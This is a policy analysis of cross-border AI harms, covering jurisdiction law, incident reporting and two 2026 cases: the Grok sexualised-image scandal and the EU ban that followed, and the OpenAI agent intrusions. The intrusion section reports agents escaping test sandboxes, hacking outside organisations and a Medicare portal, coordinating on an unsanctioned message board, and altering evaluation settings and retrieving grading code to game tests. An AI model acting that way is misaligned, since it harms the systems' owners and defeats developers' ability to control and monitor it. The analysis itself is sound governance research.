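# Cross-Border AI Harms and the Gap Between Domestic and International Rules After an Incident

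## How AI harms cross borders and who can make rules about them

Cross-border AI harm is harm in one state caused by an AI system developed, run or misused in another. Suppose a company in state A runs an AI system on rented servers in state B, and the system cuts off a hospital in state C from its patient records for two days, so surgeons have to postpone operations. The hospital may never have heard of the company. The government of C wants to find out what happened, prevent a repeat and obtain compensation, but almost everything it needs, including the logs, the engineers and the off switch, is in A or B.

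State A is the developer state, which has legal authority over the company that built or ran the system. State C is an affected state, where the harm occurs, whether or not it has any authority over the company. One incident can have dozens of affected states, including the developer state. State B has authority over the machines, but this matters less than it might seem because the company can rent others elsewhere. "State" here means a country, but the European Union counts as one jurisdiction because it writes common AI law for its members.

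### Five routes from A to C

The example leaves open how the system came to hurt the hospital, and that makes a large difference to who could have stopped it.

The simplest way for AI harm to cross borders is through a product that a company offers worldwide, such as the faulty diagnostic tool that the hospital bought from A. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer detection algorithms that learned from patient data in rich countries and misdiagnose patients in poorer ones, where skin tones and disease profiles differ. A defect like this appears wherever the company offers the product, and the company can often fix it everywhere with one update. Oweke points out that the buyers' governments know little about how the developer builds the system and have little influence over it. The harm in the Grok image scandal of 2026 also spread through a product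 offered worldwide.

The hospital need not be a customer at all if the system is an agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing, writing code and running it. An agent on a server in B can log in to a computer in C, or alter software that the hospital depends on. It may do so through an error or because somebody is exploiting it, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* warns of both. (OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026.)

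Alternatively, the system works as designed, but a criminal in a fourth state, D, uses it to write the program that locks the hospital's records. The company in A is then a supplier to the attacker, and it can close the criminal's account if it notices the misuse.

Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself, they can run the model on their own machines. The company that developed it cannot filter or monitor that use, and it cannot recall the copy. Some copies are lawful, because many developers publish their weights, and others are stolen. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that models move between jurisdictions trivially and that published weights are available anywhere, while training or deploying the same model may be legal in one country and illegal in another.

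The last route is the failure of a shared service. The hospital's software comes from a local firm, but the firm built it on a large model from A. If that model goes down or starts giving worse answers, all the software built on it fails at the same time, in every country that uses it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a related case in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical advice chatbot on a free model from a US company, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but it is unsettled whether the US company is liable to anyone.

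Tran uses examples like this one to argue that cross-border harm is a normal product of how the industry works, because data, chips, training, adaptation and use are routinely spread over several countries. Cloud computing is also international, but its customers have contracts with an identifiable provider. A base model passes through many parties, each of which may change it, so a fault is hard to trace to any one of them. Tran presents this as a conceptual argument, so it supports the claim that such harms will recur better than it supports any estimate of how often. Real events also combine the routes. For example, a thief can copy the weights in A and hand them to an extortionist in D.

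### Why C can seldom give orders in A

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. It includes a power to make rules and a power to enforce them, and the two differ greatly in geographic reach. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) concludes that computer networks have not changed the basic law of jurisdiction. The European and Chinese lawyers who wrote it agree on this even though their governments regulate the internet very differently.

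For making rules, the main bases are territory, nationality and effects. In the hospital case:

- State B can claim authority from territory, because the servers stand there. So can A, if the company's staff gave the system its instructions from an office in A.
- State A can also claim it from nationality, because the company is a national of A. A state may regulate what its nationals do abroad, and this basis is the least disputed.
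- State C can claim it from effects, because the damage happened there.

C's claim has a respectable precedent in the *Lotus* case. In August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him. In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court in The Hague, ruled for Turkey. Although the officer had been on a French ship, the effects of his conduct occurred on a Turkish one, which the law treated like Turkish soil, and the judges found no rule that stopped Turkey from prosecuting him.

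The judges went further and held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to acts abroad unless some rule forbids it. Lawyers no longer fully accept this. Van Benthem and colleagues read state practice since then as requiring a government that wants to regulate foreigners abroad to show a connection between itself and the conduct. The conduct's effects on the state can provide that connection, but this principle developed in competition and securities law, and some lawyers doubt that it extends much beyond them. It is also unsettled how large the effects must be. Conduct on a global network can have effects almost anywhere, so a loose test would let any state regulate almost anyone on the network.

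Some legislators have already passed laws that cover foreign AI companies. According to a passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), the EU's AI Act can bind providers wherever they are, as long as there is an impact on the EU market. A California law covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that it applies regardless of where the company is registered. So C can pass a law against what happened to its hospital that also covers companies in A.

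Enforcing it abroad is harder. The same *Lotus* judgment that allowed Turkey's prosecution also held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule that permits it, and this half of the ruling still stands. Inspectors from C cannot walk into the company's offices in A and ask for the logs. They cannot fetch the logs over the internet either. *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching text from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, explains that entering computers in a foreign country without permission violates that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace or stop an attack.

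C can ask another state for help. Many states have treaties on mutual legal assistance, under which one government collects evidence for another, but van Benthem and colleagues describe the procedure as slow, and electronic evidence may be gone by the time it ends. Sometimes investigators do not know which country the data is in, so they cannot tell which state to ask. States can also consent in advance. The parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime allow one another to obtain stored data across a border if the person with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. This does little for C if the company is unwilling to cooperate.

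A large exception is that a state can act against people and companies present in its own territory. Turkey could try the officer in the *Lotus* case because he had come ashore there. Similarly, if a company has an office, employees, a bank account or many paying customers in C, the government of C can act entirely at home by fining the local subsidiary, seizing money or forbidding the product. The EU has enforced its data protection law against foreign firms. A state with a small market has less leverage, and a company with no presence in the country can ignore it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* mentions lawyers in Italy and South Korea who could not get US-hosted sites to take down their citizens' content, for lack of jurisdiction. Of the five routes, the worldwide product gives C the most leverage over the company, because the seller wants to keep selling, and agents and copied weights give it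 the least.

International law does not fill the gap by itself. It binds states but, as Just Security points out, not companies. It arguably obliges A to take care that systems on its territory do not hurt people elsewhere, but no central authority enforces that duty. Van Benthem and colleagues also find no customary rule for ranking the claims when A, B and C all want to apply their own laws to the same event. They doubt that anyone could write a simple, non-arbitrary ranking, because the state where somebody acted is often not the one with the most at stake.

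### Incidents, near misses and lasting harms

All this assumes that C knows an incident has occurred. The usual definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which explains it in *Name it to tame it*. An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The hospital case qualifies at least as a disruption of infrastructure. If harm has not occurred but plausibly could, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

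A near miss is narrower than a hazard because something has already gone wrong, and luck or a quick reaction prevented the harm. For example, the agent has obtained an administrator's password for the hospital's network, and an engineer in A disconnects it with minutes to spare. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. A near miss qualifies if it reveals a way of failing that other systems or countries share. The paper also lists a few events that warrant an immediate alarm, before anyone has confirmed harm, including theft of a model's weights, AI help in making weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its system.

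Near misses are a particular problem for affected states because they may leave no trace outside the company in A, whereas a locked hospital is visible in C. Domestic rules often don't cover near misses either. Gomez and colleagues find that the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, mostly begin only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

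A lasting harm continues after the event that caused it, or has no such event. A hospital can restore its computers within a week of an attack, but patient records that the intruder published stay public for good. Gomez and colleagues therefore judge whether a harm is reversible by asking whether anyone can contain it, regain control of the system, restore the technology, and restore society to where it was. The first three may be possible even when the fourth is not.

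They use the term "standing condition" for continuing harm that has no beginning and no end, and their main example is psychological. OpenAI reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs are not diagnoses, and the figure does not measure how many of these people the chatbot made worse. Rules written for incidents handle such a condition badly. Counting it as an incident would put every country on constant alert, which people would soon ignore, but not counting it would mean that a harm to a great many people is never discussed.

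### Binding and non-binding agreements

Since C cannot give orders in A, it needs an agreement with A, which may or may not be legally binding. A treaty is binding, and a state that breaks it must stop the violation and repair the damage. The injured state can respond with countermeasures such as sanctions, or sue if both states accept a court's jurisdiction.

Governments also sign many texts that create no such obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, has been working on a definition of these texts. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the Commission's drafting committee has provisionally defined them as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations, and have no other binding effect, under international law. An everyday example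 is a sister-city agreement, in which two towns promise each other school exchanges and festivals and neither expects to be sued if the plans fall through.

The words "as such" matter because a non-binding text can help to interpret a treaty later, and it can have binding effects inside a country through that country's own law. A promise that no international court would enforce may therefore still change what a company in A has to do.

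### Four levels of coordination

Legal form is thus a poor measure of how much an agreement contains. A better measure is what the agreement adds to each state's domestic rules. Any arrangement between jurisdictions that adds to those rules is an international layer, which can be thick or thin. Later sections measure every arrangement by the four levels below, which are illustrated with everyday examples from a block of flats where the pipes sometimes leak.

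1. Talks. Governments meet, exchange views and perhaps publish principles. The neighbours agree over coffee that leaks are a nuisance.
2. A contact channel. Governments name the people who can reach each other when something happens, and nobody has to call. The neighbours swap phone numbers.
3. Agreed duties. Each government promises to do something specific, for instance to tell the others about an incident within a set time. The neighbours sign a note that whoever has a leak will ring the flat below within the hour, even at night.
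4. Checks with consequences. Somebody else verifies that a government keeps its promise, and breaking it has a cost. A plumber inspects every flat once a year, and the building turns off the water of any owner who fails.

A treaty that only obliges ministers to meet once a year is at the first level, however formal it is. A non-binding text can reach the third level if its promises are specific, and even the fourth if someone checks whether they are kept and breaking them has serious consequences. If A and C pass identical laws without any arrangement between them, the hospital may be safer, but there is no international layer.

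## From incident to domestic law in the Grok image case

A government can change its own law after an incident without asking any other government, yet most incidents change nothing. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why some do, in a model that The Option Space applies to AI. A problem has to become undeniable, usually through a dramatic event or a shocking statistic. Experts need to have a workable solution ready, and the politics have to be favourable, for example because the public mood has shifted or interest groups support a change. When these three conditions coincide, a policy window opens, and for a short time the law can change a great deal. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs still have to push a proposal through before the window closes.

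These ingredients are easy to find once a law has passed, so the model is better at explaining past laws than predicting new ones. It becomes more useful when combined with a list of the institutions a state already has when the window opens: regulators, courts and a legislature. Regulators can start an investigation within days if an existing law covers the harm. Prosecutors can seek searches and penalties through the courts. The legislature is slower, but only it can ban something that was previously legal. An incident therefore tends to lead to a new law in a fairly regular order. People see the harm, regulators and prosecutors try the laws they have, the attempt exposes what those laws miss, and legislators write the missing rule into a bill. In the EU, the Grok scandal went through all of these steps in eleven months.

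### How many images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users can give it instructions through its account on X, Musk's social network. Image generation became free for all X users in December 2025 (Jauze, *AI-Generated Sexual Images*, 2026). Red Hot Cyber dates the start of the flood of sexualized images to 29 December, when Musk announced that users could edit any picture on the platform with one click. Users did not need the consent of the person in the picture. They could give an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and the Grok account would post the result on X.

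The best-known figure, 6,700 images an hour, comes from Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, the realistic fake images that AI can make of real people. Oh counted the images posted to X by the Grok account over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026 that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That rate amounts to about 160,000 images in a day. The other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to the fuller version of the story in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Gomez and colleagues, who use the case to test their escalation criteria, credit the 6,700 figure to the European non-profit AI Forensics and call it a peak, but it is Oh's average for one day, which may not have been the worst.

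AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) measured the share of Grok's images that were sexualised, using more than 20,000 images from the last week of December. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people looked like women. Google's Gemini model estimated that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger.

Estimates of the total are less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, put it at about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to a news agency report in SpaceDaily. That is more than 11,000 an hour, well above Oh's count. The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The figures aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ, and AI Forensics' "minimal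 attire" would include an invented person in a swimsuit. But they all indicate abuse on a far larger scale than with earlier tools.

### What governments did, and what X changed

X first blamed users, warning in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Governments wanted changes to the product, and Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the steps they took. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) treats the scandal as a test of the EU's existing laws. In the table, "by" marks the latest date a step could have happened.

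| Date (2026) | Jurisdiction | What it did | Existing law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | United Kingdom | Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X | Online Safety Act, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | Indonesia Tribune |
| From January | EU | The European Commission began an investigation and ordered X to preserve internal documents; a data protection investigation also began | Digital Services Act (on platforms) and GDPR (on personal data) | Seck and Maier; Just Security |
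| By 22 January | India | Began an investigation and demanded compliance reports | National law on illegal images | The New York Times; Just Security |
| By 22 January | Malaysia | Began an investigation and banned Grok | National law on illegal images | The New York Times; Just Security |
| By 22 January | Indonesia | Banned Grok | National power to block a service | SpaceDaily; Just Security |
| Early 2026 | California | The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | State law | Just Security |
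| Early 2026 | France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's offices in Paris | National law, alongside the EU's | Just Security |
| Early 2026 | Brazil | The chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised content or face legal action | National law | Just Security |

All of these governments could act under existing law, but their powers differed in how quickly they worked and how much they could demand. A ban like Indonesia's takes effect at once, but it blocks the whole chatbot, and only inside the country. An investigation leaves the service running and can end in a large fine, but that may take a long time. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after it began.

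The European case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before they launch it and then reduce those risks. Seck and Maier argue that such a large number of images makes it more than likely that X did not assess the risks in good faith. That failure would violate the Act even if X later removed every image.

In the United States, some senators instead asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, which would have hurt the company without any finding that it had broken the law.

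On 9 January, X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. It later stopped Grok worldwide from altering pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. It blocked Grok from generating such images from scratch only in jurisdictions where they are illegal.

AI Forensics then repeated its measurement and found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). A paywall alone would reduce the number of images more obviously than the share, so the drop suggests X had also changed what Grok would produce. On Grok's own website and app, though, users could still make images far more explicit than any on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images there of people who seemed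 to be minors.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Investigations enforce existing rules, and the existing European rules had a gap. The Digital Services Act covers platforms where people share images, so it applied to Grok inside X. It does not cover a separate app that digitally undresses someone in a photograph and returns the result to the user. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes, but as Seck and Maier point out, a label does not stop anyone from making the image. The code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models listed such images as a risk that developers could choose to consider.

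In mid-January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools. On 22 January, BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) quoted the Commission as "looking into the matter". The demand could have gone no further, because normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it can keep looking into a matter until the policy window closes.

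The EU happened to be considering a suitable bill already. On 19 November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The bill contained no such ban, but Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, can amend the Commission's proposals. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland told the other governments that it supported using the Omnibus for a ban but asked for careful drafting. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill through Parliament, later told Euronews (2026) that people had noticed a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to fill it.

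The Omnibus also had a deadline. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a law to postpone some of its duties had to be in force by then. An amendment to this bill was therefore unlikely to get stuck for years. It went through as follows:

- 13 March: the Council agreed its position and added bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service.
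- 26 March: Parliament adopted its own position, including a ban, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, as the press release European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records.
- 7 May: negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes the new ban as following from the Grok scandal.
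- 16 June: Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.
- 29 June: the Council approved it too, which Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced.
- 24 July: the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal, and it entered into force three days later.
- 2 December: the ban began to apply, as European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

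In Kingdon's terms, Grok created the problem and the members of Parliament were the policy entrepreneurs. The solution fits his model less neatly, because there was demand for a ban in January but no agreed wording until May. The entrepreneurs did, however, have a bill ready to put it in. That bill may also have helped politically. Seck and Maier find it remarkable that Parliament and the Council agreed on a new restriction while the EU was otherwise deregulating. The package gave companies more time and banned a widely hated product, so it offered something to supporters of both deregulation and new restrictions.

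The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it offers a system meant to produce such material. It also does so if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The second test is the relevant one for a general chatbot like Grok, which is not sold as a nudification app. A user breaks the ban only by using an AI system for the purpose of making the material.

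The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. The same law gives the Commission power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so a future Grok case would go to the Commission rather than to 27 national authorities.

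Yet the ban would not cover many of the images that made Grok notorious. Seck and Maier warned in March that many images on X, such as those of women in bikinis, might fall outside the proposals. The final text keeps that limit and exempts realistic pictures of partly nude people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. The ban applies more clearly to the nude and sexual images from Grok's website and app than to the ones that caused the outcry. It is also unclear how effective a safeguard must be. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies must comply before the guidance is final.

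Despite its reach, this is a domestic rule. It binds xAI when xAI offers Grok in the EU, and a user in a country without such a law benefits only if xAI chooses to apply the same safeguards everywhere.

### Was this an easy case?

Just Security's account describes no joint action by any of these governments, counting the EU as one government. In the related field of cybercrime, police forces could already help each other through the Budapest Convention's round-the-clock contact network, but it serves only the convention's parties and only for law enforcement. Just Security argues that nothing comparable exists for AI harms in general.

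It then draws a larger conclusion. Child sexual abuse material is illegal everywhere and no free speech tradition protects it, so governments had nothing to argue about. They were also willing to act, since the major jurisdictions all responded within days. If they still could not produce a common response, they will hardly manage one when they disagree about whether something is harmful at all. Just Security blames missing infrastructure for this and not a lack of political will. (Other explanations, to which a later section turns, give governments' incentives a larger part.)

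Everyone agreed about only a small share of the images, which weakens the premise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that fewer than 1% of the sexualised images appeared to show children. Most showed adults, and the law on those varies, even within the EU. Non-consensual intimate images of adults are illegal in many member states but not yet in all, and a directive that criminalises several forms of such abuse across the EU takes effect only in 2027. Governments that could not agree at home on whether a fake bikini picture is illegal were not going to agree with each other within two weeks. The argument still holds for the images of apparent children, because an estimated 23,000 of them in 11 days should have been enough on their own to prompt a common response.

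A more basic objection is that the world did not need a common response because separate pressure worked. X restricted Grok within two weeks of Musk's announcement, without a treaty. Just Security says that xAI complied country by country, only where the images were illegal. That is true of newly generated images, but the scandal started with edits of real people's photographs, and X blocked those everywhere, including in countries whose governments had done nothing. The drop that AI Forensics measured is good evidence that the change on X was real.

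It is hard to say what caused X's retreat, because the bans, the investigations, the senators' letter and a great deal of public anger all came within a few weeks. The anger alone might have been enough. But companies tend to respond to threats like fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and the loss of whole national markets, so these probably played some part.

The pressure came late, though. By the highest estimate, Grok produced three million images in about the time X took to impose its first restriction. A duty on the developer state to act on behalf of other states might have helped, because that state could order xAI to change the product for all users at once. A faster exchange of information between governments would probably not have helped much, since the images were public.

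It was also incomplete. Where X blocks images only in jurisdictions that forbid them, a woman's protection depends on the law where the user is rather than the law where she lives. Even if Indonesia bans Grok, a user in a more permissive country can still make a sexual image of a woman in Jakarta and send it to her family.

Domestic law was also easy to enforce in this case. The Grok account posted the evidence in public under its own name, and one company, xAI, controlled the system and wanted to keep its users in the countries that were threatening it. If xAI had published the image model's weights, Ofcom would have had nobody to fine for most of the images.

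## The 2026 OpenAI agent intrusions and the domestic response

The OpenAI intrusions were much harder to see from outside than Grok's images, which anyone could view and count on X. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. The United States was the developer state and Australia was an affected state, but nobody in Australia knew about the intrusion until OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in September.

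### What the agents got into

AI companies test their agents internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, to find out what the agents can do. Tests of hacking skill are supposed to run in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The best-known intrusion of 2026 started in a sandbox. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, said in mid-July that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an autonomous agent. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

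OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Two days after the announcement, the FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities.

In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

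Other companies then looked through their own records, and the disclosures came quickly:

- On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations. It had found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.
- On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

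Ortutay notes that a contractor, a startup called Irregular, was running the tests in both the Google and Meta cases. A spokesperson for Irregular traced Meta's incident to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Across these incidents, the agents generally got in by exploiting software flaws or using passwords and other credentials they had found, guessed or stolen.

Some of the disclosures were not voluntary. Google confirmed its case after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. The agents had written roughly 18,000 posts to the dormant wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI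 had filed the episode under misalignment, the term for an AI system doing something its operators did not intend. The Hugging Face case, by contrast, had gone through the usual procedure for a security incident. A company that files an event under misalignment may treat it as a research finding, and researchers are under less pressure to warn the website's owner.

By late September OpenAI was conducting a large-scale review of its agents' past internet use. On 25 September it said that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, though it found no sign of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models on 26 September.

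In the most complete count, from early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company said it was spending over $500,000 a day on its search for incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated chips to process some 50 petabytes of data, so the total could still grow. The total is also a poor measure of severity because it can include both serious break-ins and minor ones.

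### How Australia found out

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal the agent entered publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the intrusion the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

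Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Somebody at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the public models' safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had left a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

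The table below uses Australian dates, so it lists the entry as early on 19 June. Most accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Some of the later dates come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Days since entry | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the Medicare portal | Information Age |
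| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the entry internally | Information Age |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Information Age |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia's security staff find the email | Information Age |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | Information Age; Bot Mutiny |
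| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | Information Age |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details | Bot Mutiny |
| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | Ortutay |

OpenAI sent the notice in a five-paragraph email to an inbox that was meant for security tips from the public and that Services Australia checked once a day. The company had better routes available. Richard Marles, as acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not bring the matter up.

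Australia had no mandatory reporting regime that would have required OpenAI to send the email, and in October the government was still considering one. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, which does not help when that organisation has not noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it would have been better to send partial information early. OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

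Up to 54 of the 97 days between entry and publication passed before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim, and the Australian government took another 14 to tell the public. A notification deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the second of these periods. If OpenAI had been obliged to notify Australia within three days of documenting the entry, Services Australia could have had the email by mid-August. To shorten the first period, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they worked. It instead found this case in a retrospective review of what its security team called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

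The Australian delays were shorter, but they matter for anyone designing such a duty. The email took nine days to reach the people responsible for coordinating a national response, and a legal deadline for the sender would not have shortened that delay.

### What California and the EU required OpenAI to report

OpenAI did have reporting duties elsewhere. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

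The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody without authorisation gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

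The definition of "catastrophic risk" lists several kinds of conduct by a model, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The conduct counts only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second kind of critical safety incident requires that a risk of that size has come true. The Medicare intrusion appears to match the listed conduct, but an agent reading some files on a statistics server falls far below the harm threshold. Albanese himself called the direct implications minor.

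The third kind doesn't apply either, because nobody was hurt. That leaves the fourth, which requires no injury. It doesn't fit the Medicare case well, since the agent's known misconduct was towards Services Australia and not OpenAI, but it fits the events around Hugging Face better. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The wording would allow a prosecutor to call that subverting the developer's controls, but it would also allow OpenAI to answer that the agents hid nothing from it, or that cheating on a test does not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

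Even if the Medicare intrusion had qualified, OpenAI's report would have gone to an office in California. Counting from 12 August, it would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. The law allows state officials to pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. It also does not require the developer to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have complied in full without informing Australia. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so Australia could not have used that law to request a copy.

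The EU's AI Act has a comparable duty in Article 55, for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
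- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Medicare intrusion seems to meet none of these tests. Hugging Face could perhaps claim serious harm to property, depending on what the intrusion cost it.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further, setting a five-day deadline for a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which include cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, which signatories use to show that they comply with the Act. The break-in at Hugging Face is a strong candidate for a serious breach. The Medicare case is a weaker one because it had few consequences.

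The Act may not apply to either case. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these agents were running in internal training and evaluation. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the drafters had in mind companies that deliberately test a product outside the laboratory, and it is unclear how this limit applies to an agent that got out by accident. The Commission also could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after both intrusions.

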